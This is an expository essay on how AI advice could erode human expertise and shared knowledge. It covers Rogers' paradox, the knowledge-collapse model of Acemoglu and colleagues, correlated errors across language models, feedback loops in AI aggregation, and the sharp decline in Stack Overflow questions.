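The paradox can arise even if the AI is better than a crude average. Suppose it gave the answer most people supported. It would be right far more than 58% of the time while many people still learned for themselves, but its success would lead more of them to copy it. Rogers notes that his conclusion holds for any pattern of copying in which copiers do worse as they become more common and eventually fall behind learners. The main effect of a better summary of human knowledge is that fewer people learn for themselves.

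The argument fails if the AI can learn from the world by itself, for example by running code or taking physical action. If it finds the right behaviour 90% of the time without human help, consulting it is better than learning alone no matter how many people consult it, and the share of adapted agents rises to 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.84. Collins and colleagues likewise found large gains when the AI learned well with little effort, whether or not people checked its answers. When it learned badly with little effort, it often picked up wrong answers and made the population worse off unless people checked them.

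A successful AI of this kind makes everyone better off and leaves almost nobody learning independently. That may be sensible as long as the AI stays good, but few people would be able to notice if it began to fail.

An AI can also make people better at learning for themselves, as a tutor or laboratory tool might. In the simulation, this raises average success directly, because everyone's success is tied to that of individual learners. Increasing the success rate of learning from 0.66 to 0.80 would raise the share of adapted agents from 0.58 to 0.71, while removing the cost of learning would raise it only to 0.61.

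Rogers also left out several things that could make copying more useful. In his model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, and nobody improves on what they copy, so copied knowledge only gets older. Scientists and engineers do improve on what they copy. If AI users check, correct and extend the answers they get, and pass the results on, their use of AI can add to knowledge.

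Both models also have a safeguard that real professions may lack. When copying starts to do worse than individual learning, individual learners become more common again, and they can always learn from scratch with the same chance of success. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, learning draws on a shared stock of general knowledge, which can fall to zero.

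## Can better AI advice destroy the knowledge it depends on?

A decline in shared knowledge encourages learning in Rogers' model but discourages it in the model that Acemoglu and colleagues published in February 2026. For example, a doctor who does not understand how a disease works gains little from examining a patient closely. As medical knowledge declines, doctors therefore put less effort into examining patients and leave their successors with even less knowledge.

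### The model

In each period, everyone estimates a general fact and a fact about their own case. An estimate is right if it is within one unit of the truth. Being right about the case is worth nothing to someone who is wrong about the general fact. Being right about the general fact alone may be worth something. For example, a doctor can give a standard treatment without a careful examination.

Studying a case produces both kinds of knowledge. But what it adds to general knowledge only helps the next generation, and each person's contribution is tiny, so nobody takes it into account. The AI gives advice about individual cases and adds nothing to general knowledge. A person's payoff is

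*U* = *v* *P*(*X*) + *w* *P*(*X*) *P*(*Y*) − *e*^*α*/*α*

Here *X* is the precision of general knowledge, which everyone in the community shares, and *Y* is the precision of what the person knows about her own case. *P* is the chance of being right at a given precision, such as 68% at a precision of 1. The value of getting only the general fact right is *v*, the extra value of getting both right is *w*, and the two add up to 1. Effort is *e*, and *α*, which is greater than 1, determines how quickly the cost of effort rises.

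Her precision about her own case is

*Y* = *s* + *λe* + *A*

where *s* is the precision she starts with, *λ* is what she gains per unit of effort, and *A* is the precision of the AI's advice. She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

*wλ* *P*(*X*) *p*(*Y*) = *e*^(*α* − 1)

Here *p*(*Y*) is the rate at which her chance of being right about the case rises with precision, and it falls as *Y* grows. People therefore study more when they inherit more general knowledge, and less when the AI's advice is better. If *s* is 1, an AI with a precision of 0.8 raises the chance of being right about the case from 68% to 82% without any study, and halves the gain from studying a little.

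General knowledge then changes from *X* to *X*′:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *F*) + *D*

The inflow *F* is the precision that everyone's study adds in one period. It equals the effort per person, times the number of people who share what they learn, times a constant for how informative their study is. The drift variance *D* measures how much the general fact changes before the next period, as when new diseases appear.

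### How a stock of knowledge runs down

Suppose the stock of general knowledge and the inflow are both 1, and the drift variance is 0.5. Study raises the precision from 1 to 2, which lowers the variance from 1 to 0.5. Drift then adds 0.5, which returns the variance to 1, so the next generation also starts with a precision of 1. A level that stays the same from one generation to the next is a steady state.

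If the inflow drops to 0.5 and stays there, the stock falls to 0.86 after one period and 0.81 after two, and settles near 0.78. It settles at 0.4 with an inflow of 0.1, and at about 0.14 with an inflow of 0.01. A small stock is easy to maintain because drift does little further damage to knowledge that is already vague. When the stock is near zero, maintaining half as large a stock takes only a quarter of the inflow. A fixed inflow, however small, therefore keeps general knowledge from vanishing.

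General knowledge can vanish only if the inflow keeps falling as the stock falls. Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1%. In the model, this elasticity equals 1/(*α* − 1).

The next table applies the model's formulas to a community that starts with a stock of 1. In this example, general knowledge is worthless alone and a person's own study adds only slightly to her precision. Before AI, people get both facts right 47% of the time. An AI with a precision of 0.8 immediately raises this to 56%, while general knowledge is still unchanged. Later results depend on the elasticity.

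| Elasticity of effort | Inflow just after the AI arrives | Long-run stock | Both facts right in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0% |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the stock can fall all the way to zero in this self-reinforcing way only if the elasticity is above 4. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it cuts the chance of being right about the general fact by a factor of about 1.4, so the return to effort falls by the same factor. Maintaining the smaller stock takes a quarter of the earlier effort. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to half, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to exactly the quarter needed. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and the stock shrinks further.

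The threshold of 4 depends on the model's assumptions that errors follow a bell curve and that an estimate counts as right if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth. Other assumptions could give a different threshold.

Below the threshold, a community that starts with any general knowledge at all ends up at the same positive steady state. Above it, there can be three steady states. With an elasticity of 6 and no AI, the community in the example has steady states at 0, 0.32 and 1. It loses all its general knowledge if it starts below 0.32 and moves towards 1 if it starts above.

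More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the upper steady state. In the example, they meet at about 0.61, when the AI has reduced the return to effort by only 3%. If the AI gets any better, the positive steady states disappear and the stock of knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. A tiny improvement in AI can therefore cause a large loss of knowledge in the long run.

Acemoglu and colleagues call the steady state at zero "knowledge collapse". According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), Peterson used the term differently in 2025, for a progressive narrowing of the knowledge people encounter, which can happen even if nobody learns less.

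### Why welfare rises and then falls

People can end up worse off even when the elasticity is far below 4. The next table shows the same community's long-run position at an elasticity of 1, for AI systems of different accuracy.

| Precision of the AI's advice | Stock of general knowledge | Right about own case | Right about general fact | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 68% | 68% | 47% |
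| 0.8 | 0.75 | 82% | 61% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 92% | 52% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 97% | 38% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 99.7% | 19% | 19% |

Once the advice is good, further improvement adds little because the chance of being right about one's own case can't exceed 100%. But each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it is left. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare therefore has a single peak as the accuracy of advice varies, provided that people start with at least a modest amount of information about their own cases. The peak can be at zero accuracy, as in this example with an elasticity of 3, where even slightly accurate advice lowers the long-run chance of getting both facts right.

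Welfare falls towards zero as the AI's accuracy grows without limit, whatever the elasticity. A low elasticity makes the decline gradual and rules out a tipping point, but does not prevent it. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that with a low elasticity, the best AI would be about as accurate as technology allows. This result comes from their own simplified version of the model and holds only if technology cannot make advice very precise.

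In all of these cases, the AI's advice stays equally accurate but becomes useless because people lack the general knowledge to combine with it. Kallel and El Louadi predict that AI recommendations will also get worse as people contribute less, and treat this as the model's most distinctive prediction. The published equations do not include that effect, because they hold the AI's accuracy fixed.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) models an AI whose accuracy depends on what people find out. Facts change over time, people write about what they know, and the next AI is trained on their writing. If finding something out costs 30% of what a right answer is worth, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%. If it were any lower, more people would investigate for themselves and the next AI would improve. People end up no better off than without AI, as in Rogers' paradox, but knowledge does not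 collapse.

Which account fits a field better depends on what people do when shared knowledge gets worse. An engineer who finds that the AI's answers are out of date may run her own tests, but only if she still understands the field well enough to design them.

### The benefit of sharing, and its limits

Wider sharing always raises long-run welfare in the model. If twice as many people share what they learn, the same effort per person adds twice as much to the stock of shared knowledge. The larger stock then makes effort more worthwhile, so people study more. If there is a tipping point, wider sharing also lowers it, so a community can recover from a worse starting position.

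But the number of people sharing their knowledge has to grow enormously to offset improvements in AI. In the example with an elasticity of 6, collapse becomes certain once the AI's precision passes 0.03. If a thousand times as many people shared their knowledge, that limit would rise to about 1.5, and with a million times as many, to 3.2. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. When advice is already precise, each extra unit of precision cuts the return to effort by about 40%, which at this elasticity cuts effort by 95%. The community would have to become about 20 times larger to offset that.

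The accuracy that is best for welfare also grows with the logarithm. In very large communities it approaches 1/*α* of the level at which collapse becomes certain. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a planner would keep a safe distance from the tipping point. That distance is fairly short, because a tipping point exists only if *α* is below 1.25, which puts the best accuracy at more than 80% of the accuracy that destroys general knowledge. Aiming for the best accuracy would therefore require good measurements, which matters for Acemoglu and colleagues' proposal of a temporary moratorium on AI advice followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

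### AI that pools or creates general knowledge

Real AI systems also answer general questions, which the basic model leaves out because it assumes that the internet and other tools already pool general knowledge well. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI widen the sharing of general knowledge as its advice improves. General knowledge still shrinks towards zero unless each extra unit of precision multiplies the reach of sharing by enough to make up for the lost effort. By their formula, that factor must exceed 1.65 if the elasticity is 1, and 7.4 if it is 4.

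AI also does not necessarily pool people's knowledge better. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that an AI that updates too quickly on people's beliefs cannot reliably improve learning across a broad range of settings. They also find that replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

Another extension adds synthetic data, meaning new general knowledge that AI produces without human effort. If AI adds a fixed amount each period, the stock cannot fall to zero. In the earlier example, AI that contributed half of the original inflow would keep the stock at or above 0.78 even if nobody studied. Acemoglu and colleagues show that more accurate advice still lowers the stock for any given amount of synthetic data.

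That result holds the AI's discoveries constant while its advice improves, but the same technical progress may well increase both. Under the law of motion, if AI alone adds as much general knowledge as people used to add, the stock will end up at least as high as before AI, however little people study. AI discoveries also increase human effort in the model, because people can do more with what they learn when general knowledge is greater.

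A third extension loosens the link between studying a case and contributing to general knowledge by making each contribution proportional to *e*^*β* rather than to effort *e*. The elasticity needed for a collapse is then 4/*β*. If *β* is one half, it rises to 8, because even people who study very little contribute a fair amount. If *β* is zero, people contribute the same amount however much they study, and the mechanism for collapse disappears. People in this extension still cannot choose to work on general questions for their own sake, as many researchers do.

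### People who contribute for other reasons

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same age and has the same motives. In human evolution, women past childbearing age used their decades of experience to help keep their descendants alive. Professions have similar people, such as senior doctors who train others and maintain standards. They don't do this to solve their own cases, so good AI advice about cases doesn't remove their reason to do it. Robbins points out that even a few such people, like synthetic data, would add a flow of knowledge that doesn't depend on anyone else's effort, so zero knowledge would no longer be a steady state.

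This is a strong objection to the claim that knowledge would collapse completely, because small inflows have large effects when knowledge is scarce. If these specialists supplied a tenth of the original inflow in the example, the stock of knowledge would never fall below 0.4. But people could still end up worse off. With a stock of 0.4 and an AI of precision 0.8, they would get both facts right 39% of the time, compared with 47% before AI.

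But senior experts were once beginners who learned from cases. If beginners stop learning this way, the extra inflow will fall after a long delay. Robbins proposes that institutions create posts for senior practitioners to evaluate and correct AI output, which could keep the inflow up for as long as there are qualified people to appoint.

Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the mechanism but traces it to a cause that predates AI. Finance, advertising and online platforms already pay well for predictions about particular people and poorly for checking claims or reasoning in public. In Fetzer's view, institutions created this gap in rewards and AI widens it, though he does not measure the gap. He proposes public institutions that reward verification. In the model, this amounts to wider sharing, which would help whatever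 the cause.

### How much rests on an unmeasured number

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection to the model is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, which they expect to differ between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, and many enjoy being good at their work, so they may keep learning even when AI gives good answers. The MIT Stone Center likewise expects AI to erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it in professions with mandatory training.

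The best reply is that, in the model, better advice reduces long-run general knowledge even if effort responds only weakly. But the elasticity of effort affects how large the reduction is, as the first table shows, and whether there is a tipping point. Without an estimate of that elasticity, the model cannot support a forecast for any particular profession.

Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure the response by comparing teams or firms that get capable AI assistants at different times. Researchers would track public contributions, such as documentation and published explanations, and would count people who stop contributing separately from people who contribute less. They would also need to check whether contributions had merely moved to private chats and internal wikis. Such a study would measure the response over a few years, but the model's steady states depend on the response over generations.

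Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, but the threshold of 4 refers to the response of effort to its return. If AI halved the return to effort, effort would fall by half if this second elasticity were 1, and by 94% if it were 4. Suppose that public contributions track effort and fall by 25%, roughly as they did on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The elasticity would be above 4 if AI had reduced the return by less than 7%, but below 1 if AI had reduced it by more than 25%. To estimate the elasticity, researchers therefore have to measure the change in the return as well as the change in contributions.

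The strongest related evidence comes from simulated financial markets. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) finds that more capable forecasting algorithms can lead investors to analyse public records instead of gathering private observations, so less private information reaches prices. Trades based on this analysis also help investors who could not have analysed the records themselves. In experiments with neural networks as traders, wider adoption of the algorithms made prices more informative for these investors and less informative for advanced ones. This supports the idea that good analysis can displace fresh evidence, but it doesn't show how sharply human effort responds to better AI advice.

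### New kinds of knowledge and old alarms

The model includes only two kinds of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object that AI may create new kinds, such as skill in framing problems for machines and evaluating their output. If it does, a model that includes only the losses would exaggerate the damage.

However, general knowledge in the model is not limited to any particular subject. Knowing which scans an AI tends to misread would count, because it is useful to everyone and goes out of date when a new version appears. People would still have too little private reason to produce and share it. The objection is stronger if AI weakens one kind of knowledge and strengthens another, because a single stock of general knowledge cannot represent both changes.

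Kallel and El Louadi also note that people have raised similar alarms before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and later generations worried about printing and the internet. These technologies extended human memory and spread knowledge to more people.

But the model would predict this history, because writing and printing mainly help people share general knowledge, which encourages learning. The model predicts harm only from advice that replaces a person's own work on a case. Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI agents may differ from earlier tools because they can take over the reasoning itself.

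AI may also help people contribute what they learn, for example by helping a doctor write up a difficult case for publication or a programmer document a repair. In the model, this has the same effect as wider sharing, because each hour of study adds more to general knowledge. This help would have to grow as fast as sharing would to keep up with improving advice.

### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 change

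The assumption that new general knowledge comes only from people no longer holds in mathematics. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.

Acemoglu and colleagues had allowed for this. They describe their basic model as a reasonable approximation for fields in which checking is slow or costly, but make an exception for games, searches for algorithms and formal proofs, where a program can check whether the AI has succeeded. The AI can therefore learn things that no person knew. This makes the version of the model with synthetic data the right one for mathematics, with a large contribution from AI. A collapse in the stock of known theorems now looks very unlikely.

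Economists cannot run a program that confirms whether a research question matters or whether a proposed explanation is true. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares 912 AI-written economics papers with human work. Only seven beat the median human paper on both idea and execution, and weaker ideas accounted for about 71% of the gap in quality. These results date from April 2026, and newer models may do much better. But if people judge papers by how convincing they are, better AI may produce more convincing papers without adding as much knowledge.

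The natural sciences are in between, because an experiment can show that an AI's hypothesis is wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a future in which AI systems propose hypotheses and automated laboratories test them, so that AI contributes to knowledge independently. This seems most plausible where experiments are quick and cheap, as with many chemical reactions. It will take longer where researchers must follow patients for ten years to learn whether a treatment works. How far the original model applies to a field therefore depends on how quickly and reliably real-world results reveal the AI's errors.

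A growing stock of knowledge doesn't guarantee independent expertise. In the model, everyone can use general knowledge as soon as it exists, but a real discovery may be correct and useful while very few people understand it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a future in which human scientists direct and oversee AI researchers, and points out that this requires a continued supply of experts who developed their judgement by working on hard problems themselves. If AI makes discoveries fast enough, each scientist may be able to carefully review only a small part of what it produces in their own field.

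Catalini and colleagues discuss economic models in which AI that creates knowledge pushes human experts towards questions at the edge of a field that AI cannot yet handle, where the experts would still produce new knowledge. But Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts provide the data that automates their own work and no new overseers replace them.

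## What happens when everyone learns from the same few AI systems?

A profession can lose independent expertise even if its members keep learning as much as before. If they all learn from one AI, they pick up the same mistakes, and their agreement becomes weak evidence that they are right.

When people learn from the same AI, their agreement is still some evidence that they are right if they combine what it tells them with what they already know. Statisticians have a formula for such cases, which *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces to work by Kish from 1965.

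### How many opinions a crowd is worth

If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *r*, their opinions are worth as much as this number of fully independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0 means one person's error doesn't help to predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means everyone's errors rise and fall together. A hundred opinions whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as 100/30.7, or about three, independent opinions.

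*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose each person's estimate has an error variance of *V* and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, so their covariance is *rV*. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*², which equals *V*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *V*/*m*, so the two variances are equal when *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

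| Correlation of errors | Ten opinions count as | A hundred opinions count as | Any number counts as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If 30% of the variance in each person's errors comes from an AI they all use, that 30% remains no matter how many people's answers are averaged.

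Suppose that without AI each of a hundred people has an error variance of 1, and their errors are independent. An AI cuts each person's variance to 0.5 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.6. Each person's estimate is now twice as precise, but the variance of the group's average rises from 0.01 to 0.30. A person who uses only her own estimate has no reason to care about the correlation. The less accurate average hurts whoever needs to combine the estimates, such as a medical body that writes guidelines.

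Human errors are correlated even without AI, which makes the loss smaller. If the correlation had been 0.2 before AI, the variance of the average would have been 0.21, so the AI would raise it by less than 50%.

### Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

People could avoid sharing errors by using different AI systems, if the systems had different faults. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, and found that it can leave competing employers worse off. Firms that use the same ranking overlook the same good applicants, some of whom a firm making its own assessment could have found.

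Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether using a variety of models would solve this problem. They compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

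Some wrong answers would tempt almost anybody, so models can be expected to share errors more often than if they chose at random. But shared errors still make a majority vote less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

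Several studies from 2026 measured correlations that the formula can convert into a number of independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models how one sentence relates logically to another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates, and Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, examined forecasts of real events.

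| Source | AI opinions | Correlation of errors | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9, from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3, from GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15, from small models | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
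| Spiro | 3, from older OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last column shows how precise an average would be, but Hossain and colleagues point out that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

Kohli tested whether the models shared errors simply because some questions are hard for everyone, by comparing their majority vote with the vote of imaginary models that matched their accuracy on both easy and hard questions but made errors independently. The real vote was right 72% of the time and the imaginary one about 94%, and difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. However, answers counted as wrong if they disagreed with most of a hundred human annotators, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

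The three leading models in the table were right about 92% of the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.56, so when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated. A second opinion from a rival company's model is therefore much less likely to reveal an error than one would expect from the models' accuracy.

Variety can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the number of effective opinions doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better, 71% to 68%. A user who wants the best answer today will often have good reason to choose the same few models as everyone else.

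When separate decision-makers use similar AI systems, the same people can be rejected by all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this overlap is appropriate, since good judges would agree that some applicants are unqualified. Monoculture may also help applicants on average, because applicants whom every firm wants can choose where to work.

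### Have people picked up the errors of AI?

Errors that AI systems share make people's judgments less independent only if people adopt those errors. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Human forecasts had moved towards those of language models, but this shift was explained by the human forecasts moving towards the actual outcomes.

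This is weak evidence that people are safe from AI's errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect the size Spiro estimated, and it measured human forecasts soon after February 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, which were much less accurate than they were.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters had leaned the wrong way on much the same topics as the models. The comparison covers just five topics, so the overlap could be a coincidence. But language models learn from what people write and may well inherit human mistakes. If so, a person and an AI that agree may share an error even when the person never consulted the AI.

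### An AI that learns from its own users

Errors can also pass from AI to people and back, because people publish what they learned from AI and later systems learn from what they publish. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) is an early model of how this could narrow public knowledge. It assumes that language models tend to produce what is typical and leave out what is unusual. Learners can use traditional methods or a cheaper AI with this tendency. In the main version of the model, a 20% discount on AI content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than they are without a discount.

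If patients' responses to a drug follow a bell curve and an AI reports only those within one standard deviation of the average, it omits 32% of patients. The average stays correct, but the responses appear only about half as varied as they really are. A doctor who learned from these reports would be badly prepared for patients with unusual responses.

Peterson's learners can still seek out unusual knowledge if they think it worth the cost, which limits the damage.

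In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues examine the loop itself. Everyone in their model starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown number. People then repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. The AI also takes a weighted average of people's beliefs, and people give its answer some weight in turn:

*m* = *α*₁*p*₁ + *α*₂*p*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*p*ₙ

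*a*′ = *ρa* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*

*p*ᵢ′ = (1 − *β*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ*a*

Here *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s belief, *α*ᵢ is its weight in the AI's training, and *m* is the weighted average of all beliefs. The AI's current answer is *a*, and *ρ* is the weight that answer keeps when the AI updates, so a low *ρ* means fast updating. Person *i* gives weight *β*ᵢ to the AI's answer and the remaining weight to *c*ᵢ, the average belief of the people she listens to. A prime marks the value in the next period.

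People's beliefs eventually settle on a single number. The best estimate is the plain average of everyone's original evidence, and the "learning gap" is the distance between that average and the number people settle on. The AI helps if this gap is smaller with it than without it.

### Why fast updating is risky

Suppose city doctors have evidence that a treatment adds 100 days of life, while country doctors have evidence that it adds none. Each doctor's evidence is equally good and there are twice as many city doctors, so the best estimate is 67 days. Doctors listen five times as much to a colleague from their own group as to one from the other. Country doctors still take 29% of their opinion from the city because they are outnumbered, while city doctors take only 9% of theirs from the country. Without AI, everyone ends up believing that the treatment adds 76 days.

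The table applies the model's formulas to an AI that learns from both groups. A slow AI keeps 90% of its old answer at each update, and a fast one keeps 10%. One group gives the AI a weight of 90% and the other a weight of 10%.

| City doctors' share of the training weight | Speed | Final belief if country doctors rely on AI more | Final belief if city doctors rely on AI more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | Slow | 71 days | 66 days |
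| 67% | Fast | 78 days | 63 days |
| 50% | Fast | 71 days | 52 days |

With representative training, the slow AI improves on 76 days in both cases. The fast AI makes matters worse when country doctors are the ones who rely on it. City doctors barely change their minds, so a fast AI soon gives country doctors mostly city opinion, then learns that same opinion back from them. A slow AI keeps more of its early answer, which it formed when both groups still held beliefs based on their own evidence.

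The fast AI's developer might try to correct it by giving the two groups equal weight. That works if country doctors rely on the AI more. If city doctors rely on it more, the final belief falls to 52 days, which is further from the truth than with no AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider training weights that reduce the learning gap across a range of segregation levels between the groups and for every pattern of reliance on AI. Many such weights exist when *ρ* is above a certain value, but practically none exist when it is below that value.

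If both groups in the example relied on the AI equally, representative training would help at either updating speed, so the theorem does not mean that fast updating always does harm. But a developer rarely knows who relies on the AI and how much. Unbalanced training is more certain to do damage. With equal reliance, an AI that gave city doctors more than 80% of the weight would make the final belief worse no matter how segregated the doctors were.

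Two of the model's assumptions probably make the loop look more dangerous than it is. People receive evidence only once, at the start, so later events can't correct them. They also average beliefs mechanically and never discount a colleague who is only repeating the AI. But the model also leaves out the possibility that people put less effort into gathering evidence, and that drop in effort would make the loop more harmful.

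### Several local systems or one global one

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider specialised AI systems, in a case with two topics where each group has evidence about only one. City doctors might know about air pollution and country doctors about farm injuries. Each topic has its own local AI, which learns only from the group with evidence on that topic. That group also relies on the AI more than the other group does. These local AIs bring beliefs on both topics closer to the truth than they would be with no AI.

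If one global AI replaces them, beliefs about at least one topic get worse. In this model, each group's weight in the global AI's training is the same for every topic. Putting most of the weight on city doctors improves beliefs about pollution but worsens beliefs about farm injuries, and any other choice of weights also makes beliefs about some topic worse.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that local systems learn from the right people. It also assumes that people without evidence start with a belief of zero instead of having no opinion, so any weight on them pulls a global AI away from the truth. A real global system could also learn to trust different people on different topics, which the theorem excludes.

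Specialisation would not guarantee independence either. A pollution AI and a farm-injury AI may run on the same underlying model and inherit its blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same basic architecture shared more errors, so the independence of local systems depends on what they are built from as well as whose knowledge they add.

### Is the public record thinning?

AI systems learn from public writing, and people can check an AI's answers against it. The best-known sign that such writing is declining comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions in public. The counts in the next table come from the site's public database, as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German technology site.

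| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Recent counts of Stack Overflow questions vary with the date of the query. For December 2025, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314, and Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives 3,862. Counts for July 2026 range from about 1,200 to 1,400. These differences don't affect the downward trend, and the true fall may be steeper, because the database omits deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

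Catrinescu observes that nobody decided this should happen. Each programmer sensibly asked the AI instead of the forum it had learned from.

The site had long been shrinking when chatbots began to add to the decline, as Poleg describes in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. Newcomers complained of hostile moderation, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* notes that programmers began moving to groups on Discord and Telegram around 2020. But monthly questions fell by only about 0.6% a month between the peak and November 2022, then by about 7% a month over the next two years.

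*Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much of the early fall in Stack Overflow activity was due to ChatGPT. It compares Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The comparison accounts for any decline that all the sites shared, but not for problems specific to Stack Overflow. It also covers only the beginning of a much larger fall.

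The evidence from Wikipedia is milder. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that, among new and popular articles, editing and reading fell more for those whose content ChatGPT could reproduce more closely. PPC Land reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year. A drop in visits doesn't show that people know less, but it may leave fewer people to notice and correct errors.

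### Were the lost questions worth keeping?

Many questions on Stack Overflow were routine, and a chatbot that answers them privately saves everyone time. A database expert quoted by Techzine says AI is good at common questions but poor at problems nobody has solved before. The public record would have lost little if people had taken only the common questions to chatbots.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 969 questions posted in September 2026 are less than 1% of the total for November 2022. Even if 95% of the earlier questions had been routine, the remaining 5% would have been about 5,500 questions. Programmers must therefore also have stopped posting many harder questions, unless they now have far fewer of them.

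Experienced contributors have left too. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors found similar declines among more and less experienced users. A later University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that those with high reputations withdrew at an increasing rate. Some may have left because they found fewer questions to answer. Whatever their reasons, the site loses people who could spot a plausible but wrong reply.

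Stack Overflow has replied to its critics that the way people find knowledge has changed but the knowledge hasn't disappeared, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The archive of about 24 million questions is still there, and new problems and their solutions now appear in private chats with AI. An AI company that learned from these chats could pass the solutions on to all its users. It might even learn more from them than from a forum, because they include questions that people would have been too embarrassed to post.

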